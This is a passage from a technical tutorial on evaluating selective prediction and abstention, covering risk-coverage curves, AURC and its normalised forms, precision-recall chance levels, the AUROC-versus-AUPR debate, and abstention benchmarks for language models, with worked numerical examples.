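Research papers usually plot selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy, against coverage. On this *risk-coverage curve*, a random score gives a flat line at the classifier's error rate. An informative score gives a curve that starts at the same error rate on the right, where the system answers everything, and falls towards the left as the system answers less. Some papers instead plot accuracy against the rejection rate. This accuracy-rejection curve contains the same information.

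Many studies draw the curve for related inputs only. In the running example, this puts the random line at 140/700, or 0.20, and the detector has a risk of 98/630, or 0.156, at a coverage of 0.90. If the unrelated inputs are included and every answer to one counts as an error, the random line rises to 0.44, and the detector has a risk of 0.229 at a coverage of 0.69. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats the curve with both kinds of input as more realistic. Anyone comparing two published curves has to check which inputs each one includes.

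The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, the *AURC*. Lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the form for a finite test set. Rank the n inputs from most to least confident, and let rᵢ be the error rate among the first i. Then

AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n.

The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average selective risk over n evenly spaced coverages. Suppose a classifier answers ten related inputs and is wrong on those ranked fourth, eighth and tenth by confidence.

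| Inputs answered | Latest answer | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | right | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | right | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | wrong | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | right | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 0.300 |

The risks add up to 1.532, so the AURC is 0.153. An oracle, which ranks all three errors last, would have an AURC of 0.065. A random ranking has an expected risk of 0.30 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.30.

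In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) rewrite the AURC as a weighted error rate in which each error's weight depends only on its confidence rank. With ten inputs, the weights run from 2.93 for the most confident answer down to 0.10 for the least confident, and they average exactly 1. With a random score, the weights are unrelated to which answers are wrong, so the expected AURC is the plain error rate.

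### Separating the ranking from the error rate

The AURC depends on how often the classifier is wrong as well as on how well the score ranks its errors. An oracle makes this easy to see. If the classifier has an error rate e, the oracle's curve stays at zero until the system has given all its right answers, at coverage 1 − e, and then climbs to e. On a large test set the area under it is

AURC of the oracle = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

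The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for a perfect confidence score is 0.02 when the classifier's error rate is 20% and 0.60 when it is 87%. A perfect score on the weaker classifier would therefore have a much worse AURC than a random score on the stronger one, which has an AURC of 0.20.

The remedy is to place the oracle at 0 and random rejection at 1:

normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC of the oracle)/(error rate − AURC of the oracle).

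For the ten inputs, this gives (0.153 − 0.065)/(0.300 − 0.065), or 0.38, so the score removes about 62% of the area between a random ranking and a perfect one.

Normalised AURC appears under several names. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses NAURC, which it credits to Cattelan and Silva, and *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a normalised RC-AUC. The function-calling study also reports a *prediction rejection ratio*, which reverses the scale, so the oracle scores 1 and random rejection scores 0. Over the full range of coverages, this ratio equals one minus the normalised AURC, so 0.38 on one scale is 0.62 on the other. But the study calculates the ratio only up to rejection rates of 30% and 50%, so its figures can't be converted by subtracting them from one.

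### What the random line adds in recent studies

In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) had to normalise because their task is so hard. A tandem mass spectrum records the fragments of a molecule, and the system must pick the right molecule from up to 256 candidates. It predicts a fingerprint of 4,096 structural features and ranks the candidates by how well they match. With five networks averaged, the right molecule ranked first for only 13.12% of the test spectra, so the random-score baseline has a risk of 0.869.

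They compared scores taken from different stages of the system. These are some of the normalised areas:

| Confidence score based on | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty over the candidates | 0.347 |
| Probability of the top candidate | 0.366 |
| Similarity gap between the top two candidates | 0.439 |
| Number of candidates on the list | 0.548 |
| Total uncertainty over the fingerprint | 0.917 |
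| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.985 |

The last two scores are close to random, although both sound like sensible measures of confidence. Simply counting the candidates did far better than either. Jürgens and colleagues explain that a fingerprint can be quite certain and still fit several similar candidates. When they measured error as the distance between the predicted fingerprint and the true one, fingerprint uncertainty became informative. A score that is near the random line under one definition of error may therefore be useful under another.

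The random line also depends on how error is defined. If a prediction counts as correct whenever the right molecule is among the system's top 20 candidates, the success rate is 47.57% and the random line falls to a risk of 0.524. The best score under that definition measured how much the ranking of the top five candidates varied between the five networks. Its normalised AURC was 0.322.

The best score has a normalised AURC of 0.347 on this task, which corresponds to a raw AURC of about 0.69 under the oracle formula. The score is good at finding the more reliable answers, but averaged over all coverages, about seven in ten of the answers given are still wrong.

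Raw areas are harder to interpret when the compared methods also change the answers. Maheshwari and Raina's 2026 study of questions about music is an example. (It shares its main title, *Knowing When Not to Answer*, with the study of images and documents mentioned earlier.) They tested TinyMU, a small model with 229 million parameters, on 1,187 multiple-choice questions about recordings. They ran it once per question, then ran it four times with the options in a different order and averaged the results. They did the same with slightly corrupted audio and with different option labels, such as 1 to 4 instead of A to D.

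For the shuffled options, the reported random area is 0.407 and the reported oracle area is 0.098. The other versions have different error rates, so each needs its own random line and oracle, calculated from the formulas. The table uses the best score reported for each version.

| Version | Random line | Area | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.443 | 0.293 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled options | 0.407 | 0.261 | 0.53 |
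| Corrupted audio | 0.428 | 0.284 | 0.55 |
| Swapped labels | 0.573 | 0.451 | 0.66 |

Shuffling the options raised accuracy from 55.7% to 59.2%, which explains nearly all of the drop in area from 0.293 to 0.261. Maheshwari and Raina conclude from this drop that shuffling makes the model's uncertainty better at ranking its errors, but the normalised figures give little support for that. When entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options, is the score in both versions, the normalised area is 0.54 for each. The shuffled version is still the better system to use, mainly because it answers more questions correctly.

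With swapped labels, the score's area of 0.451 is below the 0.573 for a random ranking, so the score is informative. Comparing it with 0.407, the random-ranking area for shuffled options, would lead to the opposite error and make the score look worse than chance. One score, mutual information, did fail in this version. It measures how much the four runs disagree, and its area of 0.576 was about the same as a random ranking's.

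*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* separates the two influences in another way. It compares models trained to say "I don't know" with models that always produce an answer and then withhold it if a confidence score is too low. A trained model usually has a single operating point, so there is no curve to integrate. The comparison therefore sets the threshold of the other system to the same coverage c and splits the resulting risk into parts:

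risk = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis(1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answered questions, and G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A random score withholds wrong answers in proportion to their frequency, so its expected G_dis is r₀. If training changes no answers, the formula gives a risk of r₀ at every coverage, which is the random baseline's flat line.

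The experiments covered three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, which trains a model by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, had an average G_dis of 84.29%. A simple threshold on the original model's answer probabilities scored 59.47%, while semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks how far they agree in meaning, scored 84.64%. How good these percentages are depends on r₀, because withholding answers at random from a model that is wrong on half of its questions would already score 50%. The comparison between methods holds regardless, and it suggests that TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

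The same study found that training for accuracy alone reduced the AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score. In many of these, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones got worse, so the AURC can fall even when the confidence score becomes less informative.

Readers can use a random line even when a paper doesn't draw one, since its height is one minus the accuracy. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions, and reported large reductions in risk from abstention on both. Their table supports this for the claims, where the error rate falls from about 0.60 when the system answers everything to about 0.51 at 80% coverage.

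On the biomedical questions, by contrast, all six models had higher error rates at 90% and 80% coverage than with no abstention. GPT-4o mini's error rate, for example, was 0.515 on all questions, 0.542 at 90% coverage and 0.560 at 80%. Unless the accuracies and the risks come from different sets of answers, discarding questions at random would have done better at these two points. The increases are at most about five percentage points, so chance may partly explain them, and the curves may still fall at lower coverages. But a reader who looked only at the AURC would not notice the problem.

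### Disputes over the AURC

The main objection to the AURC is that it weights confident errors heavily. In the ten-input example, suppose the wrong answer ranked fourth were ranked first instead, with the other two errors still eighth and tenth. The AURC would rise from 0.153 to 0.337, which is worse than the 0.30 of a random ranking. Yet a right answer would still outrank a wrong one in 13 of the 21 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.62, which is better than the 0.50 of a random ranking.

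In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found that one method had a worse AURC than another on CIFAR-10, despite higher accuracy and a better ranking of errors. The cause was a handful of high-confidence errors among the first method's 446. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so mistakes in the test set may worsen a method's AURC.

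Their alternative, the *generalised risk*, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. The area under its curve, the AUGRC, weights each error in proportion to its rank. For the ten inputs, the AUGRC is 0.11 with the original ranking and 0.14 with the error moved to the top. A random ranking has an expected value of 0.165, so both rankings now count as better than random. On a large test set, the AUGRC of a random score is half the error rate.

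Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. They also argue that normalising the AURC doesn't help, because it rescales the result without changing the relative weights of the errors.

The AURC still has some merit. Selective risk is the error rate users experience, since it counts only the inputs the system answers. Franc and colleagues interpret the AURC as the expected risk when someone chooses the target coverage uniformly at random. An error at the top of the ranking is serious for a system that answers only its surest cases. However, few systems run at a coverage of 10%, and the objection is strongest for those that answer most inputs. An area over only the relevant coverages would suit those systems better, and Traub and colleagues suggest this for their own metric too.

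The AUGRC also mixes accuracy with ranking, because its designers wanted a single figure for the whole system. If it is rescaled so that the oracle is at 0 and a random score is at 1, it reduces to 2 × (1 − AUROC), where the AUROC is for telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who wants to know only whether a score carries information about errors can therefore use the AUROC without computing the areas.

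Franc and colleagues had already used the same average, which they called SELE, as an approximation to the AURC that is easier to optimise. They state that the AURC is never more than twice SELE. The ten-input example with an error at the top contradicts this, since its AURC is 0.337 and its SELE is 0.14. The two measures can differ most when a very confident answer is wrong, which is the case in dispute.

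Published AURC values also depend on how the area is computed. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of the coverage range it spans, which makes the values slightly larger. According to the same paper, pooling the predictions from five separately calibrated models gives a different AURC from averaging the five individual values. In the study of scientific claims, the most accurate model had an accuracy of 40.5% and an AURC of 0.221. This is lower than the 0.229 that the oracle formula gives for a perfect ranking at that accuracy over the full coverage range. The threshold sweep probably never reached the lowest coverages, so the missing part added nothing to the area. The random baseline for such a partial area would also be lower than the error rate.

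None of these areas reflects how bad an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC even if one system's confident errors are much worse than the other's.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* builds the risk-coverage curve from two confidence scores with separate thresholds. At each coverage, its DS-AURC uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk. Adding a second score can never make the result worse, because its threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing. This is true even of a random second score, and the search could then find a lower risk by luck. To find the chance level of the second score, one would have to shuffle it across the inputs and repeat the whole search.

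## Precision-recall curves and their chance level

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold. It shows how good the flags are, whereas accuracy counts flagged and answered inputs together. A random score gives a horizontal line whose height depends on the test set. Many readers instead expect an area of 0.5, because a random score has an AUROC of 0.5. *Application of power-law committee machine to combine five machine learning algorithms*, a 2024 paper on oil recovery, incorrectly describes a random classifier as the diagonal of the precision-recall plot, with an area of 0.5.

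### Why the random line is flat

Let u be the unrelated share, R the recall and F the false alarm rate. The detector correctly flags a fraction uR of all inputs and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − u)F, so

precision = uR / (uR + (1 − u)F).

A random score flags, on average, the same fraction t of both groups. With R = F = t, the t cancels:

precision = ut / (ut + (1 − u)t) = u.

A random score flags a random sample of the inputs, so on average a proportion u of them are unrelated, however many are flagged. In the running example, the chance line is at 0.30, and the area under it is also 0.30. In a small test set, average precision tends to be slightly higher than u even for a random score. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the same baseline, which is only 0.09 when there is one positive for every ten negatives.

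The formula can also be used to test any single threshold, because precision exceeds u exactly when recall exceeds the false alarm rate. A point above the diagonal on the ROC plot is therefore always above the flat line on the precision-recall plot. *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* (2016) treats this as the minimum condition for a useful classifier.

### From the strictest threshold to the loosest

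Suppose a threshold sweep of the running detector gives these points. The row with 310 flags is the operating point used so far.

| Inputs flagged | Unrelated among them | Recall | Precision | Unrelated among the newest flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 19 of 20 |
| 100 | 94 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 75 of 80 |
| 200 | 178 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 84 of 100 |
| 310 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 62 of 110 |
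| 500 | 282 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 42 of 190 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 18 of 500 |

At the left of the plot, where the threshold is strict, the system rarely abstains, and nearly all of its abstentions are correct. But when it flags 100 inputs, it still answers 206 of the 300 unrelated ones. Further right, the threshold reaches scores that occur in both groups, and precision falls. At the far right the system flags everything, so precision equals the proportion of inputs that are unrelated, which is the chance level. Every detector's curve ends there, so a low right-hand end doesn't mean the score is bad.

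Precision averages over all flags so far, so it falls slowly when new flags become less accurate. At 500 flags it is still 0.56, almost twice the chance level, but only 42 of the last 190 flags (22%) were right. Those flags produced about three and a half needless abstentions for each unrelated input they caught. The score was still informative there. Only 60 of the 690 inputs left after the first 310 flags were unrelated, so flagging at random among them would have been right 9% of the time.

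A serious fault can go unnoticed at the strictest thresholds. Some related inputs, such as badly scanned digits, may get the lowest scores of all. *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* constructs a case in which a few negative examples score beyond all the positive ones. Precision stays below the chance level until recall reaches 0.123, although the AUROC is a respectable 0.78. With such a score, a system would do worse than random abstention at a very strict threshold but would be useful at a looser one. *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure* calls a rising precision-recall curve a sign of "perverse retrieval". However, the first few flags are weak evidence of this fault, because a single related input with the lowest score makes the curve start at zero.

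Joining the points with straight lines gives the wrong curve, as Saito and Rehmsmeier explain. Suppose the running detector had only its usual operating point and the option of flagging everything. It could raise recall to 0.90 by flagging a random half of the remaining 690 inputs. This would add 30 unrelated and 315 related inputs, for a precision of 270/655, or 0.41. A straight line between the two points would give a precision of 0.54 at the same recall. The error matters most for coarse scores, such as a confidence rating from 1 to 5, because their points are far apart.

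### Choosing the positive class

If the related inputs are the positive class, precision describes the answered inputs instead of the flagged ones. The detector in the running example lets through 630 related and 60 unrelated inputs, so its precision is 630/690, or 0.91, and its recall is 0.90. The chance level becomes 0.70. Because precision is now computed over a different group of inputs, the curve's shape and area need not match the original's.

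Swapping the classes and negating the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged because it depends only on how the scores rank pairs of inputs, one from each class. Hendrycks and Gimpel express this as P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the score of a success and E is the score of an error. After the swap, the recall R becomes 1 − F and the false alarm rate F becomes 1 − R. This reflects the ROC curve across the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which preserves the area under it.

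The choice of positive class should depend on which mistake matters more. Low precision means needless abstentions if unrelated inputs are the positive class, and answers to unrelated inputs if related inputs are. Unrelated inputs are often rare, in which case the chance level with related inputs as the positive class is close to 1, leaving little room to see an improvement. Some papers report both curves, and *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) still does so, with right and wrong answers as the two classes.

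The swap also moves FPR95, a popular metric defined as the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, to a different point on the same ROC curve. When unrelated inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the share of related inputs flagged when the detector flags 95% of the unrelated ones. When related inputs are the positives, it is the share of unrelated inputs answered when the system answers 95% of the related ones.

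### The 2016 tables and where detection stands now

Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the random detector's value beside every result, which makes their tables good practice for reading an AUPR. All the results here are percentages and use the maximum softmax probability as the score. The number after each slash is the chance level. The task is to tell right answers from wrong ones in the first three rows, and related inputs from unrelated ones in the last two.

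| Task | AUROC | AUPR, right or related positive | AUPR, wrong or unrelated positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, errors | 97/50 | 100/98 | 48/1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, errors | 93/50 | 100/95 | 43/5 |
| CIFAR-100, errors | 87/50 | 96/79 | 62/21 |
| MNIST against typeface characters | 85/50 | 86/50 | 88/50 |
| Newswire against weblogs | 61/50 | 88/86 | 30/14 |

On CIFAR-10, the same confidence scores on the same images give an AUPR of 100 when correct predictions are the positive class and 43 when errors are. The network was right about 95% of the time, so random scores would already get about 95 for correct predictions, but only about 5 for errors. The 43 is therefore a large improvement over chance.

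CIFAR-100 has the highest AUPR for errors of the three image tasks despite having the lowest AUROC, mainly because its network made far more errors, which raised the chance level to 21. Dividing AUPR by the chance level doesn't give a neutral ranking either. MNIST's AUPR is 28 times its chance level and CIFAR-100's is only three times, but CIFAR-100 has the larger gain as a share of the distance from chance to 100 (52% versus 47%).

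In the last row, the classifier labelled the part of speech of each word. It was trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and words from weblogs served as the unrelated inputs. The AUPR of 88 for related words is higher than the 86 for digits against typeface characters, but it is only two points above chance, while the digit figure is 36 points above. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the newswire in style. They also report that every AUROC in their experiments differed from chance with high statistical significance, so the weak signal in this row was very probably real.

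Both the networks and the detectors have changed since these results. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) compared a new detector with 22 others on natural, medical and industrial images. The new detector had a mean AUROC of 93.9%, and the next best had 89.1%. One older method, DICE, scored only 30.5% on a medical dataset, far enough below 50% to show that it usually gave the unrelated images higher confidence. Reversing the score would give 69.5%, but knowing to reverse it would require a labelled sample of unrelated images.

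Unrelated inputs that resemble the known classes remain difficult. In *AOE* (2026), four methods had AUROCs of about 75% to 78% with CIFAR-100 classes as known and CIFAR-10 images as unrelated. A method with a good average can also make many mistakes at a demanding threshold. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists a mean AUROC of 89% and an FPR95 of 34% for OpenMax, an older method, on a CIFAR-10 benchmark.

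Simple softmax scores have held up better for detecting a classifier's own errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that scores based on the output probabilities performed best at this. For detecting unrelated images that differed strongly from the training data, the best scores for convolutional networks used the geometry of the network's internal features.

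### Two equal areas on opposite sides of chance

Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, constructed two small examples in which nearly equal AUPRs mean opposite things. Each has ten inputs, and correct answers are the positive class. From most to least confident, the results are:

- weaker classifier, six right: right, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right
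- stronger classifier, nine right: right, right, wrong, then seven right

The AUPR is 0.863 for the weaker classifier's confidence score and 0.865 for the stronger one's. When Gu and Hopkins replaced each score with 200 random ones, the average AUPR was about 0.64 for the weaker classifier and 0.91 for the stronger. So the weaker classifier's score is better than random and the stronger one's is worse. The stronger classifier's AUPR is still high, even though its only error has the third-highest confidence, because almost any ranking gets a high AUPR when nine of ten answers are right.

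(The reported areas match straight lines between the points. Average precision, which uses steps, would be 0.871 and 0.878.)

Their remedy is to count pairs. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and call the pair misordered if the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Both examples have seven misordered pairs. An earlier measure divided this number by the square of the number of inputs, which gives 7/100 for both and has the same weakness as the AUPR. Gu and Hopkins divide by the largest number of misordered pairs possible. With n inputs and c right answers,

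refinement = 1 − (misordered pairs) / (c(n − c)).

The weaker classifier has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, so its score has a refinement of 1 − 7/24, or 0.71. The stronger one has 9 × 1 = 9 pairs, which gives 1 − 7/9, or 0.22.

A random score has an expected refinement of 0.5. Scores drawn independently from a continuous distribution have no ties, so in any pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has the higher score with probability 1/2. There are c(n − c) such pairs, so the expected number of misordered pairs is c(n − c)/2. The pairs overlap and are not independent, but their expectations still add. Dividing by c(n − c) and subtracting from 1 gives 0.5. Refinement is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0 if every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. The classifier needs at least one right and one wrong answer, or there are no pairs to count.

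Refinement equals the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones when no confidence scores are tied. Its formula doesn't count tied pairs as misordered, so a score that gave every answer the same confidence would have a perfect refinement of 1 but an AUROC of only 0.5. This flaw makes the AUROC the safer choice for coarse confidence ratings.

Gu and Hopkins used refinement to compare confidence scores for BERT, an early language model, on six language tasks, with ten training runs per method. On the two tasks they plot, every method scored above 0.5, but results varied considerably between training runs. The maximum softmax probability was a strong baseline, and averaging over passes through the model with random units switched off improved on it in several tasks.

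### The same detector in another mix

A detector's precision in use can differ greatly from its precision in a test, even if it treats each kind of input exactly as before. With the running detector's recall of 0.80 and false alarm rate of 0.10, the precision formula gives:

| Unrelated share (chance level) | Precision | Precision divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.889 | 1.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.774 | 2.6 |
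| 0.05 | 0.296 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.075 | 7.5 |

When 50 of 1,000 inputs are unrelated, the detector flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 related inputs. About seven in ten of its 135 flags are therefore false alarms, compared with fewer than one in four in the test with 300 unrelated inputs.

The fall in precision doesn't mean that the score has become less informative. This is easiest to see in odds, the number of right flags for each wrong one:

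odds that a flag is right = u/(1 − u) × R/F.

The odds that a flagged input is unrelated are R/F times the odds before the flag, and R/F is 8 here in every mix. In the example with 5% unrelated inputs, the flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19.

Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate the effect with a classifier that has a recall of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. Its precision is 0.60 when 10 of 20 examples are positive and 0.33 when five are. They describe the second result as relatively poor, which it is for someone acting on the predictions, but most of the drop comes from the class mix, because chance precision falls too, from 0.50 to 0.25. Making the positive class rarer also lowers the area under the curve. In an example from *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix*, it lowered the AUPR from 0.92 to 0.65, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.92.

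Chance levels vary widely between published test sets, and *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists several. In a common test with CIFAR-10, one class counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies, so a random score has an AUPR of about 0.90. MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, has defects in 73% of its test images but only 3% of its pixels, so the chance level is 0.73 for finding defective images and 0.03 for marking the defects within them.

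A test's recall and false alarm rate are enough to recompute precision for the expected mix of related and unrelated inputs. This assumes that both rates stay the same in use, which requires the same kinds of inputs as in the test. If the test used photographs of shoes and users send nearly legible letters, recall may fall too.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPR

When the positive class is rare, many researchers prefer the AUPR to the AUROC. Saito and Rehmsmeier make the best-known case for precision-recall plots. A false alarm rate of 0.10 is at the same place on an ROC plot whether half of the inputs are unrelated or only 1%. At 1%, that rate means twelve false alarms for every correct flag, though a reader may take it for a small number of errors. Precision directly measures the share of flags that are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a similar reason for reporting the AUPR, and *VAE-Inf*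 (2026) still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the conclusion that the AUPR is therefore the better metric for comparing models. They rewrite both areas in a common form. Set the threshold at the score of each unrelated input in turn, and note the false alarm rate F and the abstention rate a. Then

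AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPR = 1 − (1 − u) × average of F/a.

For a random score, F equals a on average, so the AUPR on a large test set is 1 − (1 − u) = u, as before. The division by a matters for a real detector because a false alarm lowers the AUPR much more at a strict threshold, where the system abstains on few inputs, than at a loose one.

For example, suppose four inputs, ordered from least to most confident, are related, unrelated, related and unrelated. The AUROC is 0.25 and average precision is 0.50. Swapping either the first two inputs or the last two raises the AUROC to 0.50, but average precision rises to 0.75 for the swap at the strict end and only to 0.58 for the swap at the loose end. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for neighbouring pairs in the wrong order.

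Whether the extra weight is useful depends on the application. For example, two detectors might score the running example's 300 unrelated and 700 related inputs differently. Detector A gives the lowest scores to 150 unrelated inputs and ranks the rest at random. Detector B gives the lowest scores to 140 related inputs, the next lowest to all 300 unrelated inputs, and the highest to the other 560 related inputs.

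| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUPR, 30% unrelated | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| AUPR, 50% unrelated | 0.82 | 0.64 |

A system that can abstain on only 150 inputs should use detector A, because all of its flags would be correct, compared with only ten of detector B's. If the system must never answer an unrelated input, detector B is better because it can catch all 300 with 440 flags, while detector A would have to flag almost every input. The AUROC and the AUPR disagree because the detectors' curves cross. Class imbalance isn't the cause, since the two areas disagree even when the classes are balanced. According to *Resolving power* (2023), they always rank two models the same way if one model's curve is never below the other's.

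McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for uses where missed positives have serious consequences. They recommend the AUPR where false alarms are costly and only the top candidates matter, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They don't object to reporting both.

They also warn that choosing models by AUPR can favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Repeatedly adjusting the scores to raise the overall AUPR improved the ranking mainly in the first group, and under one procedure it worsened the ranking in the second. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives, and the effect was clearer where the shares differed more. An abstaining system that serves two groups of users could have the same problem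 if one group sends more unrelated inputs.

A search of over 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed AUPR was better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that didn't make the claim.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that someone who will act on the flags needs to know their precision, which the AUROC doesn't provide. But this is a reason to report precision at a planned threshold on a realistic mix of cases, and the area under the precision-recall curve is a poor substitute for that. McDermott and colleagues have the stronger argument on comparing models. The AUROC also has a fixed chance level, which helps when testing whether a score carries any information.

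*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual conditions in reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main metric and AUPR as a secondary one. One of its detectors, CUSUM, has an AUROC of 0.495 and an AUPR of 0.556, with a chance level of about 0.5 for both. A reader who saw only the AUPR might think CUSUM has some skill. CUSUM may do slightly better than chance at strict thresholds and worse at looser ones, or its AUPR may be slightly above chance because of how the area was estimated.

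The benchmark also shows that 0.5 can be the wrong chance level for AUROC on sequential data. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on undisturbed runs of a simulated moon lander when the later steps were labelled as if a disturbance had begun, evidently because its score changed over the course of a run even without one. When scores were compared at matching times, the same detector averaged only 0.54 on real disturbances.

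### Systems that only answer or decline

Many language models produce an answer or a refusal and no usable score, so a test gives only a single point on the plot. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, such as those that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion, leave out a necessary detail or concern events after the model's training. The datasets also include answerable questions.

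For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took existing mathematics and science problems and paired each with an unanswerable copy that left out the information needed to solve it. They used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify each response as an abstention or not. The questions that call for abstention are the positive class.

The right control is a random abstainer that declines just as often as the model. If it declines a fraction a of all questions, its expected recall is a and its expected precision is u, the share of unanswerable questions. A model with recall R and precision P has an abstention rate of a = uR/P. Rearranging this gives

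R/a = P/u,

so the model beats the random abstainer by the same factor on recall and on precision. The running detector confirms it, since 0.80/0.31 and 0.774/0.30 are both 2.58.

Llama 3.1 8B, also tested, had a recall of 0.91 on the altered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which half of the questions are unanswerable. If its precision were exactly 1, it would abstain on 45.5% of all questions. Abstaining at random at that rate would give a recall of 0.455 and a precision of 0.50.

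The benchmark's main results are for recall, because precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets. Recall alone is weak evidence, since a model that always declined would have a recall of 1. If a good share of the questions are answerable, precision near 1 shows that the model doesn't always decline. But if every question in a dataset is unanswerable, even a model that abstains at random would have a precision of 1. Each result should therefore be reported with the share of unanswerable questions, as in the tables of Hendrycks and Gimpel.

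Average recall ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 over the 20 models. Qwen 2.5 32B scored highest, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.69 and o1 at 0.66. These models are all old, so we can't infer much about current ones from these figures. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning was associated with lower recall. Recall fell to 0.43 in s1.1, a version of Qwen 2.5 32B with such training, and from 0.66 to 0.46 in a Llama model after similar training. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that reasoning training damages the ability to abstain.

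One point per model isn't enough to tell whether that ability has declined. A model that recognises unanswerable questions as well as before, but has become less willing to decline, would also lose recall and keep a high precision. It would have moved to a stricter threshold for abstaining on the same curve. Two of the benchmark's other findings suggest that this is part of the explanation. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working but still gave a definite answer, and a system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision.

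Prompts of different strictness would give several points, and asking each question repeatedly would give a rough score, the fraction of attempts on which the model declines. A single point is at a disadvantage when compared with a full curve. For example, the running detector's usual flags, treated as a two-valued score, have an AUROC of (1 + R − F)/2, or 0.85, while the full sweep in the table near the start of this section has an AUROC of about 0.91.

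The judge adds some uncertainty. In a sample labelled by people, it classified about 88% of responses correctly. Its instructions also included the label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label might be wrong. If the label influenced the judge on vague responses, precision and recall would both look better than they are, and even a model that hedged at random could appear to beat the random abstainer. Rejudging the same responses without the label would measure this effect.

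## Chance variation and the best threshold in a sweep

The chance levels given so far are averages over many random scores. On a finite test set, a single random score falls above or below its chance level, and so does a detector that is no better than random. To judge an AUROC of 0.56, a reader needs to know how often a random score does at least that well. A sweep adds a second difficulty, because when someone picks the best threshold after seeing the results, its performance is partly due to chance.

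### How far one random score strays

With m unrelated and n related inputs, the AUROC is an average over mn pairs, and a random score orders each pair correctly with probability 1/2. If the pairs were independent, the AUROC's standard deviation for 50 unrelated and 50 related inputs would be 0.01. The actual standard deviation is larger because each input appears in many pairs, so one unrelated input that gets a high score by chance puts most of its 50 pairs in the wrong order.

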